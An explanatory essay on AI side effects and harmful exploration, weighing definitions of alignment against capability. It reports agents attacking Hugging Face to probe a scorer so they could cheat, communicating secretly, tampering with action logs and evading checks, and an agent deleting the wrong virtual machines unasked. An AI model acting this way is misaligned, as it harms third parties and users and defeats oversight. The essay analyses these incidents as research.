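P(completes attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Completion rates alone can't distinguish a model that is more inclined to attack from one that is better at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model completes such an attack in 6% of runs and a newer one in 30%. If both tried in 40% of runs, the older model succeeded in 15% of its attempts and the newer one in 75%, so the newer model was no more inclined to attack but was much better at it, like the larger models in the desktop tests. If both succeeded in half their attempts, the older model tried in 12% of runs and the newer one in 60%, so the newer model was much more inclined to attack.

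Astra's score of zero for planted targets is narrow evidence about its inclinations, because the test used only two targets in unusually hard hacking challenges. An agent can leave those two alone and still attack something else.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count: Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two.

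Ignorance may have contributed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how the agents could use their internet access. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers. Those choices made attacks on strangers possible, but they don't explain why the agents carried them out, and it is hard to believe that a model trained on so much human writing needed to be told that strangers would object. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing its objective and exploring other routes.

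### An experiment on the scorer

The clearest recent case of harmful exploration also happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

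OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained an answer, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for that information, which makes it a kind of exploration that harmed a third party.

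As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were guarding against. More accurate information would have removed the agents' reason for the attack, but only because their cheating would have worked sooner.

The agents were often careful about experiments that could hurt their own chances. One planned a trick that might have interfered with the scoring of its task. It estimated that the trick had a more than 10% and perhaps above 20% chance of spoiling the task and would help in fewer than 5% of cases, so it dropped the idea. When another agent apparently wrecked its run with an experiment, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and the agents became much more cautious about similar experiments.

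This is what Turner's argument about exploration predicts when an agent's own objective is at stake. The agents were much less cautious about experiments that threatened Hugging Face, even though they recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Turner remarked that knowing what people object to does not motivate a paperclip maximiser, and this description fits most of these agents well.

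That doesn't fit all of the agents. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines because of the ethical risk, though it went on using access it shouldn't have had. A third vetoed a proposal to contact a real person under false pretences. Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely limited what agents did.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Several of them already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour. The agents evidently showed more concern for their peers than for Hugging Face.

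These findings have limits. About 95% of the agents were a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were Sol. The investigators ran classifiers on only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that their behaviour was unwanted. They relied heavily on Sol to analyse the material and caught it making mistakes, including a tendency to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

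Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since May. A system card's scores for a finished model don't cover such events, just as an agent's flawless final route on DeepMind's island didn't show its earlier steps into the water.

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their riskier training that summer. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements, but kept holding back some smaller ones. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described a pause of several weeks in Anthropic's higher-risk training environments. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI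 models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped an affected training run in September and paused other work with its most capable models, after an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access.

All of these measures came from outside the agents. Neither company was willing to wait for its agents to become competent enough to explore safely by themselves.

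### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that does harm may be pursuing the wrong goal steadily, or it may be blundering. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They put the same task to the same model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistakes, to 1, when its mistakes have no pattern.

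Error-incoherence is easy to calculate when an outcome is either right or wrong. Suppose a robot breaks a vase with probability p. If a broken vase scores 1 and a whole one 0, the average score is p, so the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to a total error of p. The error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, which is 1 − p.

Suppose one robot always breaks the vase in the kitchen and never the one in the hall, while another breaks the vase half the time in either room. Both break a vase on half their trips, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5, because anyone who knows which room the first robot is in can predict what it will do.

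Hägele and colleagues used this squared form for programming tasks, where code either passes a test or fails it. For multiple-choice questions they used a version for probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the model's probabilities on a single attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over all attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the variance.

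They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

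The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

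Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That supports the view that many side effects are failures of skill. It also suggests that greater capability won't remove them soon, because people give better agents longer and harder tasks. Averaging the answers from 32 attempts reduces the variance to about 1/32 of that of a single attempt, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as a robot breaking a vase.

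*The Hot Mess of AI* notes that its conclusion doesn't extend to wrong objectives. It further divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designer intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because the answers treated as correct were in fact correct. Where the training objective is wrong, they worry that this part will come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. A robot whose reward leaves out the vase is an example. The paper therefore offers little argument against Turner, whose worry the researchers share.

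An agent can also be misaligned even if its harmful behavior looks inconsistent. A robot that breaks the vase whenever its owner is out, and only then, has an incoherence of 0.9 if the owner is out on one trip in ten and the measurement treats all trips as the same task. If the measurement treats trips with the owner out as a separate task, the incoherence falls to 0.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much this choice can matter. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was under way, over 90% joined in. Treating "joined the attack" as a yes-or-no error gives those agents an incoherence below 0.1. Among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, the 700 or so attackers were at most a few per cent, which gives an incoherence above 0.95. (The agents also influenced one another, so they weren't independent attempts in the way the measure assumes.)

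### Ignorance or indifference

The damage an agent causes doesn't show whether it knew that people would mind, even if it causes that damage consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives a typical case. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

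Perhaps Sol honestly thought it had found the right machines. Or perhaps it had doubts and cared more about finishing. The value of asking gives some idea of how sure a helpful agent would have had to be. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10 points to the user, wiping the wrong machines loses 100, and a question costs 1. At 90% certainty, the choices are worth

- going ahead: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
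- asking first: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

With these numbers, going ahead is the better choice only above 99% certainty. So either Sol was far too confident about which machines the user meant, which would be a capability problem, or it gave too little weight to the user's loss, which would be an alignment problem.

OpenAI attributes such cases to both a faulty motive and a false belief about what the user wants. The motive is overeagerness to complete the task, and the belief is that anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited is allowed. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since an agent that badly wants to finish has an incentive to adopt that belief.

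In OpenAI's test of warnings, every run begins right after the agent has encountered a restriction, so Sol couldn't have been unaware of it. Sol still tried to get around the restriction 64% of the time. However, some of the restrictions were access errors, which even a conscientious employee might take for a technical fault.

A better test is to tell the agent what people want and see whether it changes its behaviour. This is how the helpful robot differed from the reward maximiser. OpenAI's office tests come close to this, because they compare each model with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval. With the policy, Sol's unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Its data leaks fell less, from 14.1% to 8.8%.

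Sol may have caused much of the first kind of harm because it didn't know that the user wanted to be asked. But a written policy gives an order as well as information, so an agent trained to follow written rules would also improve, even if it cared nothing for users. To isolate the effect of the information, a tester could give the agent only a fact, such as "the owner has no other copy of these files", and leave it to draw the conclusion.

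The agent's written reasoning is more direct evidence, and it is the main reason to think that the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of bounds. But it is fallible. Shayegani and colleagues saw agents reason one way and act another, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. In the Hugging Face case, agents tampered with the records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the investigators found only small-scale tests of this.

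An agent's attempts to hide its conduct can also reveal that it knew the conduct was unacceptable, since it has little reason to conceal what it thinks everyone would accept. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agent took steps to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The agents in the July attack often reasoned about evading automated checks, but only rarely about evading people. That is a little reassuring about their attitude to human overseers, but it doesn't support the claim that they didn't know their conduct was unacceptable, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them for it.

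METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The answer could change how a case is classified, even if the agent's reasoning stayed the same. If training had rewarded Sol for finishing jobs and never penalised it for wiping the wrong machines, its overconfidence would come from a wrong objective, and the harm would no longer count as a mistake under DeepMind's scheme.

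## How the answer changes with the definition, and what the label decides

DeepMind's scheme is one way to classify what Sol did when it wiped the wrong machines. Other definitions classify it by what Sol was trying to do, or by whether it could have picked the right machines.

### Four definitions

The broadest definition comes from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, where AI alignment means the whole research topic of building advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes in the real world.

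Christiano thinks this is far too broad. Nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it turn out well, so the definition would include AI ethics and even capability research by anyone who expects more capable AI to be safer. Under it, an engineer who improved a robot's steering so it stopped clipping vases would be doing alignment research. Christiano's own definition covers only whether the AI is trying to do what its operator wants.

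Wei Dai defends the broad usage on historical grounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group, used to work on "Friendliness", which included finding out what people's values are, and Dai understood "alignment" as a new word for the same thing. Christiano replies that by 2014 MIRI was already calling a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, which is close to what he means. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch noted that people use "alignment" both for getting an AI to *try* to do what someone wants and for getting it to *succeed*. He called the first intent alignment and the second impact alignment.

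DeepMind's definition depends on what the AI knew, in the broad sense of "knew" that includes anything present in its training.

John Wentworth, commenting on Shlegeris's post, proposed a different test. If an issue appears at only one level of capability, it usually isn't about alignment. A system has an alignment problem if someone asks it for something and gets a result they didn't want, when it "could have" given them what they wanted. He applied this test to Google Maps as well as to superintelligent AI, and thinks the main difference is how much damage a misaligned system can do. Shlegeris called this a reasonable definition, but said not everyone uses it. Shah agreed with Wentworth that the core problem is the same at every level of capability, but added that the solutions can change. With a weak system, for example, people can often solve the problem in practice by putting a human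 in the right place.

### Four broken vases

Suppose four robots each break a vase. The first doesn't realise that its arm will knock the vase over. The second sees that the vase will break but thinks it is rubbish. The third knows that the owner loves the vase and breaks it anyway to save two steps. The fourth wants to find out whether vases survive a collision.

Christiano himself classified cases like the unforeseen and misjudged damage. The other entries below are inferences from each definition. Arbital's definition is about advanced AI, so in its column the robots count as advanced and the vase as something that matters a great deal.

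| Why the vase broke | Arbital | Christiano | DeepMind | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot didn't foresee the damage | alignment | capability | mistake, unless the cause lies in the robot or its training | depends on "could have" |
| Robot didn't know the owner would mind | alignment | capability, if it was trying to help | depends on why it didn't know | his two tests conflict |
| Robot knew and went ahead | alignment | alignment, with exceptions | misalignment | alignment |
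| Robot wanted to learn | alignment | depends on whom it was learning for | depends on what it knew | depends on whether it had a safer way to learn |

DeepMind's definition can count unforeseen damage as misalignment, even when it looks like incompetence. Suppose the robot's neural network represents the vase as top-heavy, but its planning doesn't use that information. Because the network represents the reason for the accident, the harm counts as misalignment. If the vase broke because of a hidden crack instead, the harm would be a mistake. Shah and colleagues give a real example of a mistake, in which an AI took a joke seriously and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. But if a probe could have detected the sarcasm in the model's internal activity, their definition would seem to make this misalignment too.

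Under Wentworth's definition, the answer depends on what "could have" means. The robot was physically able to take the detour and spare the vase, but nothing it knew gave it a reason to. Wentworth said only that the system could have done better "in some sense", which fits either reading.

If the robot thought the vase was rubbish, DeepMind's scheme classifies the case by where that belief came from. Shah and colleagues describe a share-trading AI that was rewarded in training for making money and penalised if it was caught insider trading. It may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, and they count this as misalignment because the training produced the belief. By contrast, a medical AI that sees only digital records may make a bad decision because staff passed on the crucial fact aloud, which they count as a mistake.

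Wentworth's two tests give different answers for the same robot. The robot could have left the vase alone, which suggests an alignment problem. But Shlegeris expects a sufficiently capable system to understand what people want, so this kind of ignorance should disappear as capability grows, which suggests it isn't an alignment problem.

The definitions come closest to agreeing about a robot that knew it would break the vase and went ahead. The main exceptions under Christiano's definition arise because it focuses on what the operator wants. A robot that breaks a vase to reach a fire extinguisher may rightly think that its operator would accept the loss. A robot that breaks a neighbour's vase can also be fully aligned with its operator, if the operator doesn't care about the vase.

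An AI that overrides people for their own good is a harder case. Shah and colleagues imagine one that plans a city in which every neighbourhood has the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fakes polls and hides complaints. This counts as misalignment in DeepMind's scheme. Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends on whether "what people want" means what they say now or what they would say if they were better informed. He admits that this part of his definition still needs clarifying.

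Christiano would ask whether the robot that broke the vase to learn something expected the knowledge to help its owner. DeepMind would ask whether the robot knew the experiment would do harm, but that question has no clear answer if the robot put the risk at 10%. Wentworth's answer depends on what else the robot could have done. If it could have asked its owner, it had a way to give the owner what they wanted. But in Kosoy's two worlds with a trap and no advisor, no learner could have known which action was safe.

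### Safety without alignment

Wentworth uses a separate label, safety, for measures that limit harm without making a system better at doing what people want. One example is preventing an AI from doing anything very different from what it did in training. He thinks this might be a reasonable precaution but has little to do with alignment.

He pictures a trade-off between safety and capability. Progress on alignment lets people use a more capable system at the same level of safety, while safety without alignment mostly picks a different point on the existing trade-off. He calls this picture a severe oversimplification, but it fits the vase example well. If there is a 30% chance that the owner would mind losing the vase, the robot's options are worth, before counting any harm to the owner:

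- no precautions: 6 points, with a 30% chance of damage the owner minds
- a ban on touching vases: 4 points, with no such damage
- asking the owner and acting on the answer: 4.9 points on average, with no such damage

The ban trades 2 points for safety. Asking is just as safe but gives up only 1.1 points, because the robot can still take the short route when the owner doesn't mind. A shield is usually a safety measure in Wentworth's sense, and so is raising λ in an impact penalty until the robot barely moves.

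Shah and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off under the name "safer design patterns". One option is to limit how much an AI explores during training, which gives it fewer chances to discover ways of cheating but also fewer chances to find creative solutions that people would like. Another is to train it to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. They list this as part of their work on misalignment, but it would also prevent many mistakes, so their plan offers a partial remedy for mistakes even though it leaves them out.

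### Does "capability" mean less urgent?

Dai objected to Christiano's definition because calling a problem one of "competence" suggests that it can wait. Some of the problems he had in mind are side effects that a well-meaning AI could have on people's values. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. Or, while trying to help, it might produce a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano's definition would count such an AI as aligned.

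Christiano agreed that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and said he shouldn't have given the lower urgency of the excluded problems as a reason for preferring his definition. He still wanted intent alignment to have its own name, so that people could discuss the problems separately and compare them. He also said it wasn't obvious that alignment was the higher priority.

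Shah still thought motivation was the most urgent part, because he expected a well-motivated AI to realise fairly easily that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He would have been happy to keep Christiano's division without the suggestion about urgency, but suspected it was too late to separate the two.

Christiano's concession seems right for side effects in general. Calling them a capability problem gives no information about how many vases will break or how soon better robots will stop breaking them.

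### Who pays for the damage

A better argument for giving capability problems less attention is that companies will fix them anyway, since customers don't want a robot that keeps falling down the stairs. Critch made this argument about robustness, the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. He didn't expect research on robustness ever to be neglected, because companies need it to sell their products.

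In 2020 he rated ten research areas by how much they could help prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and by how neglected they were. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Here are four of the areas, with scores out of 10.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
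| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Making AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

These ratings predate today's language-model agents, but the reasons behind them are still useful. Learning people's preferences usually counts as part of alignment, yet Critch expected it to get enough attention because advertisers want to know what people like. So commercial pressure can solve some alignment problems too.

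He expected work on side effects to remain fairly neglected because of externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction. He thought these were harder to detect and avoid than accidents, especially when several parties cause them together. Legal systems find it easier to punish harm when one party is clearly responsible. He gave side-effect research only a moderate score for helpfulness because most of it dealt with accidents. (Safe exploration wasn't among his ten areas.)

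For example, suppose a company gains 2 points when its robot takes a route that breaks a neighbour's vase, and the neighbour loses 10. If the neighbour has a 50% chance of proving who did it and making the company pay, the company expects to lose 5 points and has a reason to fix the robot. If robots from several companies use the same route and the neighbour's chance of identifying the right one is only 10%, the company expects to lose 1 point, so it makes more by leaving its robot as it is.

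The same applies to exploration. A company has a strong reason to stop an experiment that wrecks its own robot, but less reason to stop one that harms strangers. After the attack on Hugging Face, the public could at least find out whose agents were responsible.

The alignment label doesn't guarantee that work is useful either. Critch thought that research on aligning one AI with one person was generally unhelpful for preventing extinction-scale catastrophes. He expected it to speed up the release of powerful AI and leave society less time to agree on international rules.

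### Safety scores that measure capability

Researchers can try to measure the difference between capability and safety if it is hard to settle by argument. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them into a single capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

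ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 100%, and if one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −100%. With five models, if the top two swap places and so do the bottom two, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 80%.

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the results below, a higher safety score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

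| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding unethical acts in text adventures | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

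Larger models once did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions. By 2024 the pattern had reversed, even among models without chat training, so a problem can grow with capability at one stage and shrink with it at another.

The more capable chat models knew more about ethics but didn't behave more ethically in the MACHIAVELLI text adventures. Turner's argument would lead one to expect this. But the models' MACHIAVELLI scores differed little, and Ren and colleagues warn against relying on a distinction between ethical knowledge and behaviour without measuring each case.

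Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. It recommends that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that won't go away as models grow. Testing whether a problem goes away with scale resembles the limit of competence, but uses trends in real models instead of an imagined perfect one.

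The results have limited bearing on side effects and exploration. Apart from MACHIAVELLI, the tests mostly had models answer questions rather than act. A correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the better scores, since developers may have trained their larger models more carefully.

This method works well only with many models. In OpenAI's office tests without written rules, the mid-sized model of the GPT-5.6 family did the least harm, followed by the largest and then the smallest. That gives a correlation of 50% between capability and safety. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, and three of those give a correlation of at least 50%, so a random ranking would do so half the time.

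Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning research, because intuitive arguments poorly predicted the correlations they found. That is a good reason to measure side effects before deciding that better models will avoid them. But researchers must first decide which changes to the world count as side effects, and they can't run benchmarks on systems that don't exist yet.

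### Rules that don't wait for an answer

Developers have to tell their agents how to behave whether or not researchers agree on the label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to act, uses categories that don't match the definitions above. Its examples of "misaligned goals" include an assistant that misunderstands a request to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. Christiano would call that a failure of competence if the assistant was trying to help. OpenAI lists controlling side effects as a remedy for "execution errors", in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly.

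The rules on side effects are at the "root" level, so neither users nor developers can override them. The assistant and the user must share an understanding of what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant may not go beyond that understanding even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, which rules out the kind of paternalism in DeepMind's city example.

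Within those limits, the assistant should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and avoid disrupting other people as well as the user. It should prefer actions it can undo itself to those the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it can offer to archive them instead. Any agents it delegates work to must follow the same limits, which addresses the loophole Armstrong found in impact penalties.

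OpenAI also recognises that asking for confirmation has a drawback. If an assistant asks too often, users may get into the habit of approving everything without reading it, and then asking prevents side effects no better than not asking.

These rules could help in several of the broken-vase cases. A backup limits the damage when an agent doesn't foresee the harm, and asking helps when it doesn't know what people would mind. An agent that knows and doesn't care has to be trained to follow the rules, or stopped by something outside it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Sol later wiped the wrong machines without asking.

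OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes included a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None of the main changes listed there concerned side effects.

Under the 2025 text, the assistant should also act as if side effects are real, even if it is probably in a simulation, a test or training, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This is a sensible rule for safe exploration, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test would have done much less harm if they had followed it. But a model can't follow the rule until it has learned it, and it may already be exploring while it learns.
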